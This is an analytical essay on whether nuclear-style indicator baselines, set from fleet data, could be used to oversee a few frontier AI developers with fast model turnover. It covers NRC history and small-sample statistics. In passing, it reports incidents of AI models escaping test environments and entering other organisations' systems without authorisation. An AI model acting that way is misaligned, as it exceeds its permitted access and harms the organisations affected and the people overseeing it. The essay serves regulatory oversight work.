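# Indicator baselines for frontier AI oversight when developers are few and models are replaced every few months

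## What is an indicator baseline, and how did reactor oversight get one?

An indicator baseline is the value, or range of values, that a regulator expects a safety measurement to take when a plant or firm performs acceptably. The measurement, called a performance indicator, is a number that the plant or firm reports regularly and that the regulator uses to judge how safely its managers run it. Regulators of hazardous industries use these indicators because the accidents they most want to prevent happen too rarely to be a useful measure of safety. Smaller events, such as leaks and unplanned shutdowns, happen often enough to count, but regulators can't interpret the count until someone decides how many are normal.

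One of the best documented schemes of this kind is the Reactor Oversight Process, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used to assess every commercial power reactor in the country since April 2000. It combines indicators with inspections and covers about ninety reactors, which change slowly and are mostly decades old. In frontier AI, by contrast, a handful of companies train the most capable models and replace them every few months. Whether a regulator could use baselines for frontier AI depends on what made them possible for reactors.

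The NRC adopted numerical indicators because people were dissatisfied with its judgement. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), agency staff in the 1980s and 1990s graded each plant every 12 to 24 months in broad areas such as operations and maintenance, while senior managers met separately to decide which plants belonged on a Watch List. The NRC issued the first list in October 1986 and then published one twice a year. Being listed usually led to a shutdown of one to two years, at a possible cost of $250 million to $500 million. Regional administrators could overrule the senior managers' decisions, and critics in industry, Congress and the public called the system subjective and unpredictable. In 1998 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), proposed objective indicators with fixed thresholds. NRC staff adopted much of the proposal,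 and the agency's executive director for operations, William Travers, sent their version to the commissioners in January 1999.

The thresholds below come from the NRC manual that took effect in January 2025. They may change, since the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules in September 2026 (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### One indicator, worked through

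A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, whether an automatic system or an operator triggers it. Unplanned scrams can point to bad equipment, poor procedures or human error, and some of them are the opening step of a possible accident. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives this formula:

value = (unplanned scrams in the previous four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (critical hours in the same four quarters)

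A reactor is "critical" while its chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is roughly one year of operation at 80% of capacity. Critical hours are the exposure, the amount of activity by which an event count is divided. Dividing by them affects how a plant is judged. Two scrams in 7,800 critical hours give a rate of 1.8 per 7,000 hours, but two scrams at a plant that spent half the year in repairs and ran for 3,500 critical hours give a rate of 4.0.

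A threshold is a value at which the regulator starts to respond. The scram indicator has thresholds at 3, 6 and 25, which divide its scale into four colour bands. The upper bands correspond to increases in core damage frequency, the modelled chance per year that a reactor's fuel suffers serious damage.

| Band | Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | What the value implies | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
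| Green | 3 or fewer | Performance within the industry's normal range | The operator fixes its own problems; the NRC does its routine inspections |
| White | Above 3, up to 6 | Outside the normal range; core damage frequency up by at most 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | The NRC may step up oversight |
| Yellow | Above 6, up to 25 | Core damage frequency up by at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | The NRC takes specific action |
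| Red | Above 25 | A larger rise than that | The NRC treats performance as unacceptable |

A plant that runs 7,800 hours a year scores 0.9 for one scram, 1.8 for two, 2.7 for three and 3.6 for four, and only the fourth scram takes it into White. A trend is a movement in one direction over successive periods, so a plant whose value climbs from 0.9 to 2.7 over two years has a worsening trend even though it has been Green throughout. A peer comparison sets the plant's value beside those of other plants over the same period. A regulator can use trends and peer comparisons without any threshold, but it then has to decide case by case when to worry, and the NRC was trying to move away from that.

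### The fleet as yardstick

The staff set the line between Green and White using a peer norm, a baseline drawn from the results of comparable plants. For each indicator, NEI supplied a histogram of the highest value each plant had recorded. The staff then chose a threshold, rounded to at most two significant figures, that about 95% of plants had stayed on the Green side of. For scrams, NEI's data showed that the vast majority of plants had consistently had fewer than three a year over the previous three years, and a separate agency study put the average at 2.1 per reactor-year. Based on this evidence, Travers (1999) proposed a line at 3 in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*.

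Using each plant's worst value, rather than its average, allows for luck. Scrams are rare enough that a well-run plant will sometimes have several in a year, and its worst value already includes such years. How much allowance the line at 3 gives depends on the plant's underlying rate. If scrams arrive at random at a steady rate, a plant that averages 2.1 a year will have four or more in about one year out of six, and the chance of at least one such year in three is about 40%. For a plant that averages one a year, the same three-year chance is about 6%. A fleet averaging 2.1 could therefore hardly have kept 95% of its plants in Green. The discrepancy probably arose because the average came from a study of 1987 through 1995 and scrams had become rarer by the time of NEI's data, so the normal range was changing while the staff measured it.

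The staff objected to setting the line at the mean plus two standard deviations because this gives weight to how bad the worst plants are, and so lets poor performers loosen the standard. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten plants have a worst value of 1, nine have 2, and one has 4. The mean plus two standard deviations is then about 3.1. If the worst plant deteriorates to 10 and the others don't change, the line rises to about 5.7, and a plant with a value of 5 would look normal. The 95% rule puts the line at 2 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how far outside the line a plant is.

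Two indicators nevertheless got their Green/White lines from the industry mean plus one standard deviation, using data from July 1995 through June 1997. One counts unplanned power changes, which are swings of more than 20% of full power that stop short of a scram. The other counts safety system functional failures, which are events or conditions that prevented, or could have prevented, a safety system from doing its job. If plants' results followed a bell curve, about 16% of them would fall above a line one standard deviation over the mean, so this rule is stricter than the 95% rule. The staff regarded both counts as leading indicators, likely to worsen before scrams do. Neither has a Yellow or Red band, because the staff could not tie them directly to risk. Both sets of lines were revised before the launch. After operators submitted more historical data in January 2000, the NRC lowered the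 line for power changes from 8 to 6 and raised the one for functional failures at boiling-water reactors from 5 to 6.

### Core damage as yardstick

A peer norm identifies unusual plants, which are not necessarily dangerous. For the higher thresholds, the staff therefore asked how many scrams would make a reactor measurably more likely to suffer core damage. An absolute threshold like this is based on a tolerable level of risk, a legal limit or expert judgement rather than on other plants' results.

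The staff used probabilistic risk assessment, which starts from events that can upset a reactor, follows the possible failures of each safety system, and adds up the chances of all the paths that end in core damage. They had seven simplified NRC models, six models that plant owners had built, and results from twelve more that NEI supplied. In the thirteen models that they and their contractors ran, they raised the frequency of the ordinary events that cause scrams and calculated how much core damage frequency rose. They did not change the frequency of rare, severe events, such as a major loss of coolant or of outside power, because any of those would bring a special inspection anyway. The scram rate that raised core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year guided the White/Yellow threshold, and the rate that raised it by 1 in 10,000 guided the Yellow/Red threshold.

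The staff admitted that no regulation defined unacceptable risk numerically. They took the first risk figure, an increase of 1 in 100,000, from NRC guidance on permanent changes to a plant's licence, which treats any larger increase as unacceptable. They reasoned that an uncorrected decline in performance amounts to a permanent change. For truly unacceptable performance, they chose a figure ten times higher.

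The scram rates varied from model to model. Most models put the White/Yellow value between 5 and more than 10 a year. NEI's twelve results ranged from 4.5 to 70, but NEI had scaled up every kind of scram, including rare ones, which distorted the comparison. The staff chose 6, near the cautious end. For Yellow/Red, the models gave values from just under 30 to more than 100, and the staff chose 25. That is about one scram every twelve days of operation, a rate that Travers's paper called "realistically unachievable".

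Commissioner Dicus objected to this when the five commissioners voted. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), she wrote that the threshold for unacceptable performance should be able to stand on its own, whatever other indicators might show first, and she urged the staff to set meaningful thresholds. The threshold is still 25. Her objection is hard to rebut for the regulator's daily work, because a threshold that no plant can reach will never prompt anyone to act. But the high figure also means that ordinary scrams, on their own, contribute little to the risk of core damage, so a regulator who watched only scrams would miss most of that risk.

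Risk models also use a long-run average rate, while the indicator is a single year's count, which varies by chance. The staff made no allowance for this variation when setting the White/Yellow threshold, reasoning that the indicator only helps the NRC decide where to look. They did say that a risk-based threshold is useful only if it lies well beyond what chance alone produces. The scram threshold meets this condition, since even a plant with a true rate of 2.1 scrams a year would have seven or more in fewer than one year out of a hundred.

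The models were less useful for other indicators. For some backup cooling systems, core damage frequency barely changed however long the equipment was out of service, so the staff used the outage times that plants' licences allow instead. They also modelled several indicators worsening together. With every indicator at its White/Yellow line, core damage frequency rose by between 1.4 and 2.1 in 100,000 at the Brunswick plant, depending on which generator threshold they used, and by just under 1 in 100,000 at Surry. They concluded that the NRC should take two White indicators at one plant more seriously than one.

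### Half the legal limit

Two indicators have thresholds based on each plant's own licence, so setting them required neither fleet data nor a risk model. The technical specifications that come with every reactor licence limit the radioactivity of the cooling water and the rate at which it may leak, among other things. For each of these two quantities, the plant reports its highest monthly value as a percentage of its limit. The indicator turns White above 50% and Yellow above 100%. If a licence allows ten gallons a minute of identified leakage, a reading of six is White. There is no Red band because a plant over its limit would soon have to shut down anyway.

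This is the easiest way to set a threshold, but the least informative about performance. The link to risk is indirect, and the few plants that crossed the thresholds in the staff's tests included one or two from each class of performer. A third indicator of this type, for leakage from the containment building, was left out of the final set because plants normally ran so far below the limit that they would rarely have reached White, and because they measured the leakage in different ways. Where the staff had neither usable risk results nor a legal limit, as with emergency drills, they relied largely on expert judgement.

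### Did the lines separate good plants from bad?

Before launch, the staff tested the proposed indicators on 17 reactors that senior NRC managers had already rated: three superior, four average, four with declining performance and six on the Watch List. NEI had done the same with 16 reactors it chose itself, and the staff pooled the two sets for much of the analysis. Some records went back to 1990, but the staff discarded data from before 1993 because the industry had improved so much that the older figures outweighed the recent ones.

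The indicators separated the worst plants from the best. Watch List plants typically had two or three indicators well into White, while superior plants had at most one. Average and declining plants were hard to tell apart, because both tended to have two indicators just inside White. The only two Yellow results in the exercise belonged to Point Beach 1 and 2, which the managers had rated average. Both came from the indicator for emergency generators, one of several that tracked how long safety systems were out of service. Five of the six average plants were out of Green on at least one of these safety-system indicators, compared with four of the thirteen Watch List plants with data. The NRC still describes the set as able to tell poor plants from superior ones but less effective in between.

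The scram indicator was a reasonable but limited guide to plant performance. It put five of the fourteen Watch List plants in White, along with three of the seven declining plants, one of the six average plants and no superior plants. The functional failures indicator was far better at identifying Watch List plants. It put all fourteen in White at some time between 1993 and 1997, and no superior plants.

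The indicators were weaker at giving early warning. In the year before a plant joined the Watch List, the indicator for functional failures was in White at six of the fourteen plants, the indicator for power changes was in White at three, and no other indicator was in White at any. The staff also looked at eleven significant accident precursors, events between 1995 and 1997 that had brought a reactor appreciably closer to core damage. Only four of the eleven happened at a plant where any indicator had been in White the year before.

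The agreement at the extremes can only be as good as the managers' ratings, and Travers acknowledged that the exercise assumed those ratings had picked the right plants at the right time. A consultant's study, whose findings the NRC (1997) had passed to the commissioners, gave that assumption mixed support. Most of the managers and utility executives interviewed thought that the plants on the list belonged there, but the process had sometimes been slow and its outcomes inconsistent. The ratings were also not independent of the indicators. Managers drew up the Watch List partly from performance data, and the agency was already collecting figures on functional failures, so some of the match may come from the managers having looked at the same numbers. Some plants were also on the list for design faults or other problems that no indicator covered.

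### The advisory committee divides

In March 2000, weeks before the launch, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert panel that reviews the agency's technical work, reported to the commissioners. Its *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2000) endorsed the scheme but recorded a split over the 95% line.

Some members thought the threshold was too lax to give early warning. If about 95% of plants are Green by construction, nearly every indicator will be Green nearly all the time, and the NRC will learn little from them. Operators may also read Green as good and lose a reason to improve. Other members accepted the threshold. They reasoned that the industry as a whole was performing acceptably, so the current spread of values was by definition the acceptable range, and a threshold should pick out the outliers. They conceded that 95% was somewhat arbitrary but thought it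 would do for a start.

Another group objected to using a fleet-wide distribution at all. Risk studies had shown that each plant has its own risk profile, so they thought each plant's threshold should come from its own past results. A common threshold is too lenient for a plant whose results have long been well below it. It may be unfair to a plant that is above it but has other features that compensate, and it pushes that plant's operator to improve a number for little gain in safety. The staff agreed that plant-specific thresholds would be ideal but said they could not yet set them.

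Some NRC inspectors had a similar worry. Travers (2000) reported in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* that, after a six-month trial at eight sites, regional staff disagreed over whether the new process would catch a decline before safety margins had shrunk significantly. He attributed the scepticism partly to inexperience with problem plants under the new system and expected it to fade.

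The staff's own test data support the critics' case for a stricter line on functional failures, but not on scrams. Lowering the scram line from 3 to 2 would have added four plants to the nine already in White. One was superior, one average, one declining and one on the Watch List, so the stricter line would have flagged more plants without sorting them any better. Lowering the functional-failure line from 5 to 3 would have caught twelve of the fourteen plants in the year before they joined the Watch List, instead of six. It would have added only one other plant to White from 1993 to 1997, and that plant was declining. The line nevertheless stayed at 5 for pressurised-water reactors and rose to 6 for boiling-water reactors.

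The NRC later partly accepted the case for plant-specific thresholds. One of its reports found that the indicators tracking how long safety systems were out of service had, among other faults, generic thresholds that ignored differences in risk between plants. In 2006 the agency replaced those indicators with an index that uses each system's record to estimate the change in core damage frequency, measured against an industry baseline. The scram indicator kept its common threshold of 3.

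### What the method needed

The baseline first needed a large number of similar units. About a hundred reactors were operating in the late 1990s, so the 5% beyond the Green line came to about five plants, enough for the staff to treat them as the tail of a distribution rather than one firm's bad year. Even those reactors were not all alike. Palo Verde's design lacks a backup method of removing heat that the other pressurised-water plants in the sample had. Its model reached the 1-in-100,000 rise at about 1.2 serious scrams a year, while no other plant in the sample reached it below 3.5, so the staff had to propose treating Palo Verde separately.

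The records also had to cover several years and mean the same thing at every plant. Scrams suited this well because it is clear when a reactor has shut down, and operators had been reporting shutdowns for years. But the staff could not properly test the proposed thresholds for security equipment, because plants had collected and classified their past data in different ways.

Reactor designs were stable, so the old records were relevant to the plants that the thresholds would govern. A reactor whose scrams were reported in 1993 was substantially the same machine in 2000. Performance changed faster than the hardware, and the fleet has improved since Dicus warned in 1999 that the new standards might not suit the industry ten years later and asked for periodic review.

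By then, plant owners and the NRC had also modeled the paths from a routine shutdown to a damaged core, with a probability for each step, so they could estimate how much risk a sixth or a twenty-fifth scram added. NRC staff still thought their sample of 25 models was too small to be definitive and asked for studies of more plants.

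## How few are the frontier developers, and how quickly are their models replaced?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Counts made in 2025 and 2026 range from six to about two dozen, depending on who was counting and why. That is far fewer than the hundred or so reactors from which the NRC drew its normal range.

The shortest list of frontier developers comes from a political agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page accord contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding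 and said that AI firms should police themselves.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. Such a policy sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and limit those risks. The twelve are the six companies that later signed the accord, plus Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Twenty companies had promised a policy at the 2024 Seoul AI summit or afterwards, so eight had yet to publish one. Only nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its protections.

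The longest list is of signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Many of the signatories build small or specialised models, and the Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. Meta and Nvidia are not on the list.

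The three lists include 27 companies in total, but only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are on all of them. Voluntary lists are a poor basis for a peer norm because a company can leave the group by not signing, which changes the average even though no company's safety has changed.

A regulator would more likely use a legal test that applies whether or not a company agrees to it, such as the one in California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025. The law requires a "large frontier developer" to publish, among other things, how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not name the companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI very probably meet both conditions. Amazon, Microsoft and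 Nvidia easily meet the revenue condition, so their status depends on the size of their largest training runs. That suggests roughly five to eight companies. Applied to eight companies, the NRC's 95% rule would leave less than half a company beyond the Green line.

The group would be even smaller for some indicators, because a count of incidents involving AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) means little for a company whose agents few people use. A group of American companies would also leave out competitors that the same customers can choose. In November 2026, for example, Google's cloud business was offering a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

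### Releases and retirements

Outsiders can measure model turnover, the replacement of one deployed model by its successor, from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish for software developers. OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google's release notes give the date of each new model. The site endoflife.date, which tracks how long software stays in support, lists 17 November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

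The table follows one line of models at each company. Its launch dates for Anthropic are inferred from *Model deprecations*, where the company gives a date before which it will not retire each current model. That date seems to be one year after launch. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and its earliest retirement date is 1 September 2027.

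| Company | Successive models and release dates | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) | 57 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025), 5.4 (5 March 2026), 5.5 (24 April), 5.6 (9 July), 6 Astra (3 September), 6.2 Astra (17 November) | 68 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May 2026), 3.6 Flash (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August), 3.8 Flash (2 September), 4 Hydrogen (12 November) | 44 days |

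A four-quarter figure like the scram indicator, calculated for OpenAI up to November 2026, would cover six successive top models, the last for only two weeks.

The table also omits most of the companies' releases. Anthropic launched at least fifteen Claude models between February and November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol seven days later. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google had meanwhile failed to deliver the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June. Google's pace then rose again, with four models made generally available in 36 days: Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

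Release dates alone make the replacement of models look more abrupt than it is, because old models usually stay in service for a while after new ones are released. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after releasing it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen months. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's models used to stay in service longer. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in early 2024, lasted 22 and 25 months.

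In early December 2026, Anthropic listed sixteen models as active. Any company-wide incident rate would therefore be an average over all sixteen, weighted by customer use. If customers moved to a newer, safer model, the rate would fall even though no model had improved.

Google can withdraw its models much sooner. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version. On 8 October 2026 Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash from its service for individual developers, eight weeks after the model's release. Gemini 4 Argon will last nine weeks on that service. From 15 December Google will send all requests for Argon to Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

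### Changes under an unchanged name

That kind of rerouting also makes model names unreliable. A program that requests Gemini 3.7 Flash through the developer service gets an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's enterprise platform still listed 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, so for more than a month the same name could refer to two different models, depending on which Google service a customer used. An incident report that gave only the name would not identify the model involved.

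OpenAI also offers the model name "chat-latest", which by design points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved it to a new snapshot (a fixed version of a model) twice in May 2026 and again in June, August and October. Monthly scores for "chat-latest" would look like one continuous series but cover several models.

Companies also change models after release. On 25 September 2026, three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the models' names and advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations. In March it had fixed a smaller fault of the same kind in GPT-5.4 and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Some changes probably don't matter for a safety baseline. In February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said that the model's weights, the learned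 numbers that determine its behaviour, had not changed. A regulator would need to know what kind of change a company had made before deciding whether last month's figure still applied.

### The tests change too

Turnover would matter less if each new model were tested the same way as the last, but developers and regulators also revise the tests, the scales and the testing conditions.

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its risk scale from four levels to two. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines only High and Critical. In 2024, OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" for biological risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. It published these ratings in system cards, the documents that developers use to describe how they tested a new model. A later model with the same biological ability as o1-preview would now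 fall below High, alongside models with hardly any. The original framework also tracked persuasion, for which OpenAI rated o1 medium. Version 2 tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so OpenAI's persuasion ratings end with the original framework.

The EU's code requires changes of this kind. METR quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Whenever a model reaches the top tier, its developer must add another. This keeps the scale useful for spotting the next danger, but a developer's distance from the top tier is then little help to a regulator judging whether its risk has grown.

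The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model information and tools, and it often changes from one model to the next. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had finished the game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with a harness that supplied extra tools. In another game, Slay the Spire, a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Scores on safety tests, such as tests of hacking ability, also depend on the harness. If the evaluator changes the harness, the old score is no longer comparable. Keeping the same harness does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because a tool that barely helps the old model may help the new one a great deal.

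Outside testers have also lost some of their controls. Many evaluators set a model's "temperature", which governs how random its answers are, to zero so that others can repeat their results. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature and, unlike GPT-5.1, can't run without extended reasoning. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and earlier versions reject any non-default value for Claude 4.7 and later models. Google marked the setting as deprecated in July. An outsider who tested last year's model at zero therefore can't repeat the test at that setting on many of this year's models. OpenAI has also closed the evaluation tools it offered customers and directed them to another product.

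Once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it under new conditions. Anthropic lists the loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement and has promised to preserve its models' weights. An evaluator can repair some of these breaks in the baseline by running the old and new models on the same tasks while both are available, which at Google may be a few weeks.

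### What lasts, and what is plentiful

A company changes more slowly than its models, and so do its security, the team that handles incidents and the committee that receives its reports. All twelve policies that METR compared covered accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Companies revise these policies every year or so, and Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.0 by December 2025, but a new model appears every two months. The controls in the White House accord also apply to the company. They are monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

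Incidents reflect these slower-changing factors as well as the model. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a testing environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company is responsible for a leaky test environment whichever model it is testing, and the leak will still be there for the next model unless someone fixes it. A count of incidents across all of a company's models may therefore carry over from one release to the next better than a capability test score.

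A widely used agent runs millions of sessions, each one a continuous piece of work that a user gives it. Unlike the NRC, which had many plants with few scrams each, an AI regulator would have few companies with potentially many events each.

However, sessions are a looser measure of exposure than critical hours. Since October 2026, OpenAI's agents have been able to schedule their own follow-up work within a session, so a session may contain anything from a single question to a week of work. Incident counts also depend on detection. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks for misaligned behaviour during some agent work and can stop a conversation. Because better monitoring finds more incidents, a company may look worse after installing it.

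In an invented example, six developers each report how many confirmed unauthorised actions their AI agents took per million sessions in the same quarter. An unauthorised action is one that neither the user nor the developer allowed, such as logging into somebody else's system, and "confirmed" means a person has investigated it. Developer A reports 12, B 15, C 9, D 14, E 11 and F 35.

Five of the figures lie between 9 and 15, and F's is more than twice the next highest. F may run its agents less safely than the others, but it may also have had an unlucky quarter, have just released a model that customers trust with riskier work, or employ investigators who find what the other five miss. The NRC's staff could check an outlying score against the record of the whole reactor fleet. The AI regulator can compare F with only five other companies, and most of the models behind their figures did not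 exist a year earlier.

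## Can a norm be calculated from half a dozen firms?

Data from six firms can show that one has a far worse record than the others, but six is too few to set a threshold between normal and abnormal results. In the invented example, Developer F reported 35 confirmed unauthorised actions per million sessions while the other five reported between 9 and 15, and any peer norm for that quarter has to be calculated from those six numbers.

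Even if these six firms are the whole industry, their results, which run from 9 to 35, are only a sample of what acceptable firms could produce. The regulator needs to know the full range of acceptable results because a norm also applies to next quarter's results and to firms that have yet to enter the industry.

### The highest of six

The NRC set its scram threshold at a value that about 95% of plants had stayed within. The equivalent for AI developers would be the 95th percentile of acceptable firms' rates. A regulator can roughly estimate that value from the data on ninety plants, but with six firms the nearest substitute is the highest rate observed, which is usually below the true 95th percentile.

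Each acceptable firm has a 0.95 chance of falling below the true 95th percentile. If the firms are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below it is 0.95^n, so the chance that at least one falls above it is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 26% for six firms and 99% for ninety. With six firms, then, about three times out of four the true 95th percentile would be higher than every value the regulator has.

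A random sample needs at least 59 units for a 95% chance that its worst value is at least as bad as 95% of the population. Nuclear engineers use this result, which comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks, to set limits for reactor accidents. They simulate an accident 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the worst outcome as the limit. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, treats this "95/95" level as the standard for accepting such calculations. An engineer who wants to discard the worst run and use the second worst needs 93 runs, and one who wants to use the third worst needs 124. Likewise, a regulator who suspects that the worst firm in the sample is a bad one, and so wants to use the second worst, would need 93 firms.

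By the same formula, we can be 95% confident only that the highest of six firms' results exceeds at least 61% of the results that acceptable firms could produce (0.61^6 is about 0.05). A seventh firm exactly as safe as the other six would have a one-in-seven chance of producing a higher result than all of them, compared with one in 91 for a ninety-first reactor as safe as the other 90.

Even with 59 samples, the method is rough. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a bell curve whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The method put the limit at 2.313, about 41% too high. Pal and Makai had complained in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2004) that an analyst who repeats the procedure has a fair chance of getting a higher limit than before. Engineers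 can accept both faults because a limit that is too high makes them more cautious about the reactor, and they can always run the code again. A regulator's limit that is too high lets bad firms through, and the regulator can't add more frontier developers to the sample.

### Why the usual rule lets F pass

The NRC's staff rejected a scram threshold set at the mean plus two standard deviations, which many analysts would prefer to one set at the highest value, because poor performers loosen it. One poor performer loosens such a threshold far more in a group of six than in a fleet of ninety.

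The six rates are 12, 15, 9, 14, 11 and 35, and their mean is 16. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 456, of which F contributes 361. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 9.55, so the line falls at 16 + 2 × 9.55 = 35.1. F's rate of 35 is just below the line, so F passes, although its rate is nearly three times the others' average of 12.2.

A small group also limits how far any member can stand out. In the most extreme case, all but one of n firms report zero and the last reports X. The mean is then X/n and the standard deviation is X/√n, so the last firm's z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is (n − 1)/√n whatever X is. For five firms that is 1.79, so a rule of two standard deviations can never flag any of them, even one with a thousand times as many incidents as the others. For six firms the maximum is 2.04, and a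 firm exceeds 2 only if it lies nearly eleven standard deviations above the average of the other five, measured by the spread of those five. F would have needed a rate of 38 to be flagged. A rule of three standard deviations can't flag anyone until there are eleven firms.

People who work with large amounts of data can miss the limit that a small group places on z-scores. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, looked for failing disks among 600,000 drives arranged in groups of 14. No disk had a z-score above 3.474 within its group. The team that supplied the data attributed this to physical constraints, but the cause was the formula, which limits z-scores in a group of n to (n − 1)/√n, or 13/√14 = 3.474 here.

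They also showed that the ceiling drops when several members of a group are bad. With k equally bad members out of n, it is √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)), which is 1.29 for two bad firms out of six, so two unsafe developers would make each other harder to detect.

Lowering the multiple doesn't solve the problem. Using one standard deviation, as the NRC did for two of its indicators, would set the threshold at 25.6 and flag F. But it would also flag, on average, about one firm in every group of six whose results all came from the same bell curve.

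### Leaving the suspect out

The remedy is to compare each firm with a norm calculated from the others. The five firms other than F have a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 2.39, so the threshold of two standard deviations above the mean drops to 17.0. F is more than nine standard deviations above that mean.

This test is sensitive, but it raises many false alarms because five firms give only rough estimates of the mean and spread. If all six firms' results came from the same bell curve, the test would still flag at least one firm in 43% of quarters. Cutting that to one quarter in twenty would require a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the others' mean. For F, that threshold is 22.6, and F is still well above it. A result as extreme as F's would occur by chance about once in 2,000 quarters for any one firm, and about once in 350 quarters for at least one of the six.

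Leaving out one firm doesn't help when two are bad. If E had also reported 35, F's comparison group would be 12, 15, 9, 14 and 35, and the line would be at 37.6, so both would pass. A norm based on medians works better here. The median of the six results would be 14.5, and the median distance from it 4. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for a bell curve and gives 5.9. The line, two of these above the median, would be at 26.4, and both firms would exceed it. This method fails when half the firms are bad, and no comparison between firms can detect a fault that all of them share.

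### Two sample sizes

F's case is easy to judge because its rate is so extreme. If it had reported 20, the answer would depend on how much acceptable firms usually differ, and six firms provide little information about that. The usual 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation, which assumes normally distributed data, runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate with six firms and from 0.87 to 1.17 times with ninety.

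| Number of firms or plants | Chance that the highest lies beyond the true 95th percentile | Largest possible z-score | True spread as a multiple of the estimate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1.79 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 6 | 26% | 2.04 | 0.62 to 2.45 |
| 8 | 34% | 2.47 | 0.66 to 2.04 |
| 12 | 46% | 3.18 | 0.71 to 1.70 |
| 59 | 95% | 7.55 | 0.85 to 1.22 |
| 90 | 99% | 9.38 | 0.87 to 1.17 |

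The standard deviation for the five firms other than F is estimated at 2.39, but the true value may be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.9. Two standard deviations above their mean could therefore be as low as 15.1 or as high as 25.9. A firm at 20 would be abnormal by the first threshold and unremarkable by the second.

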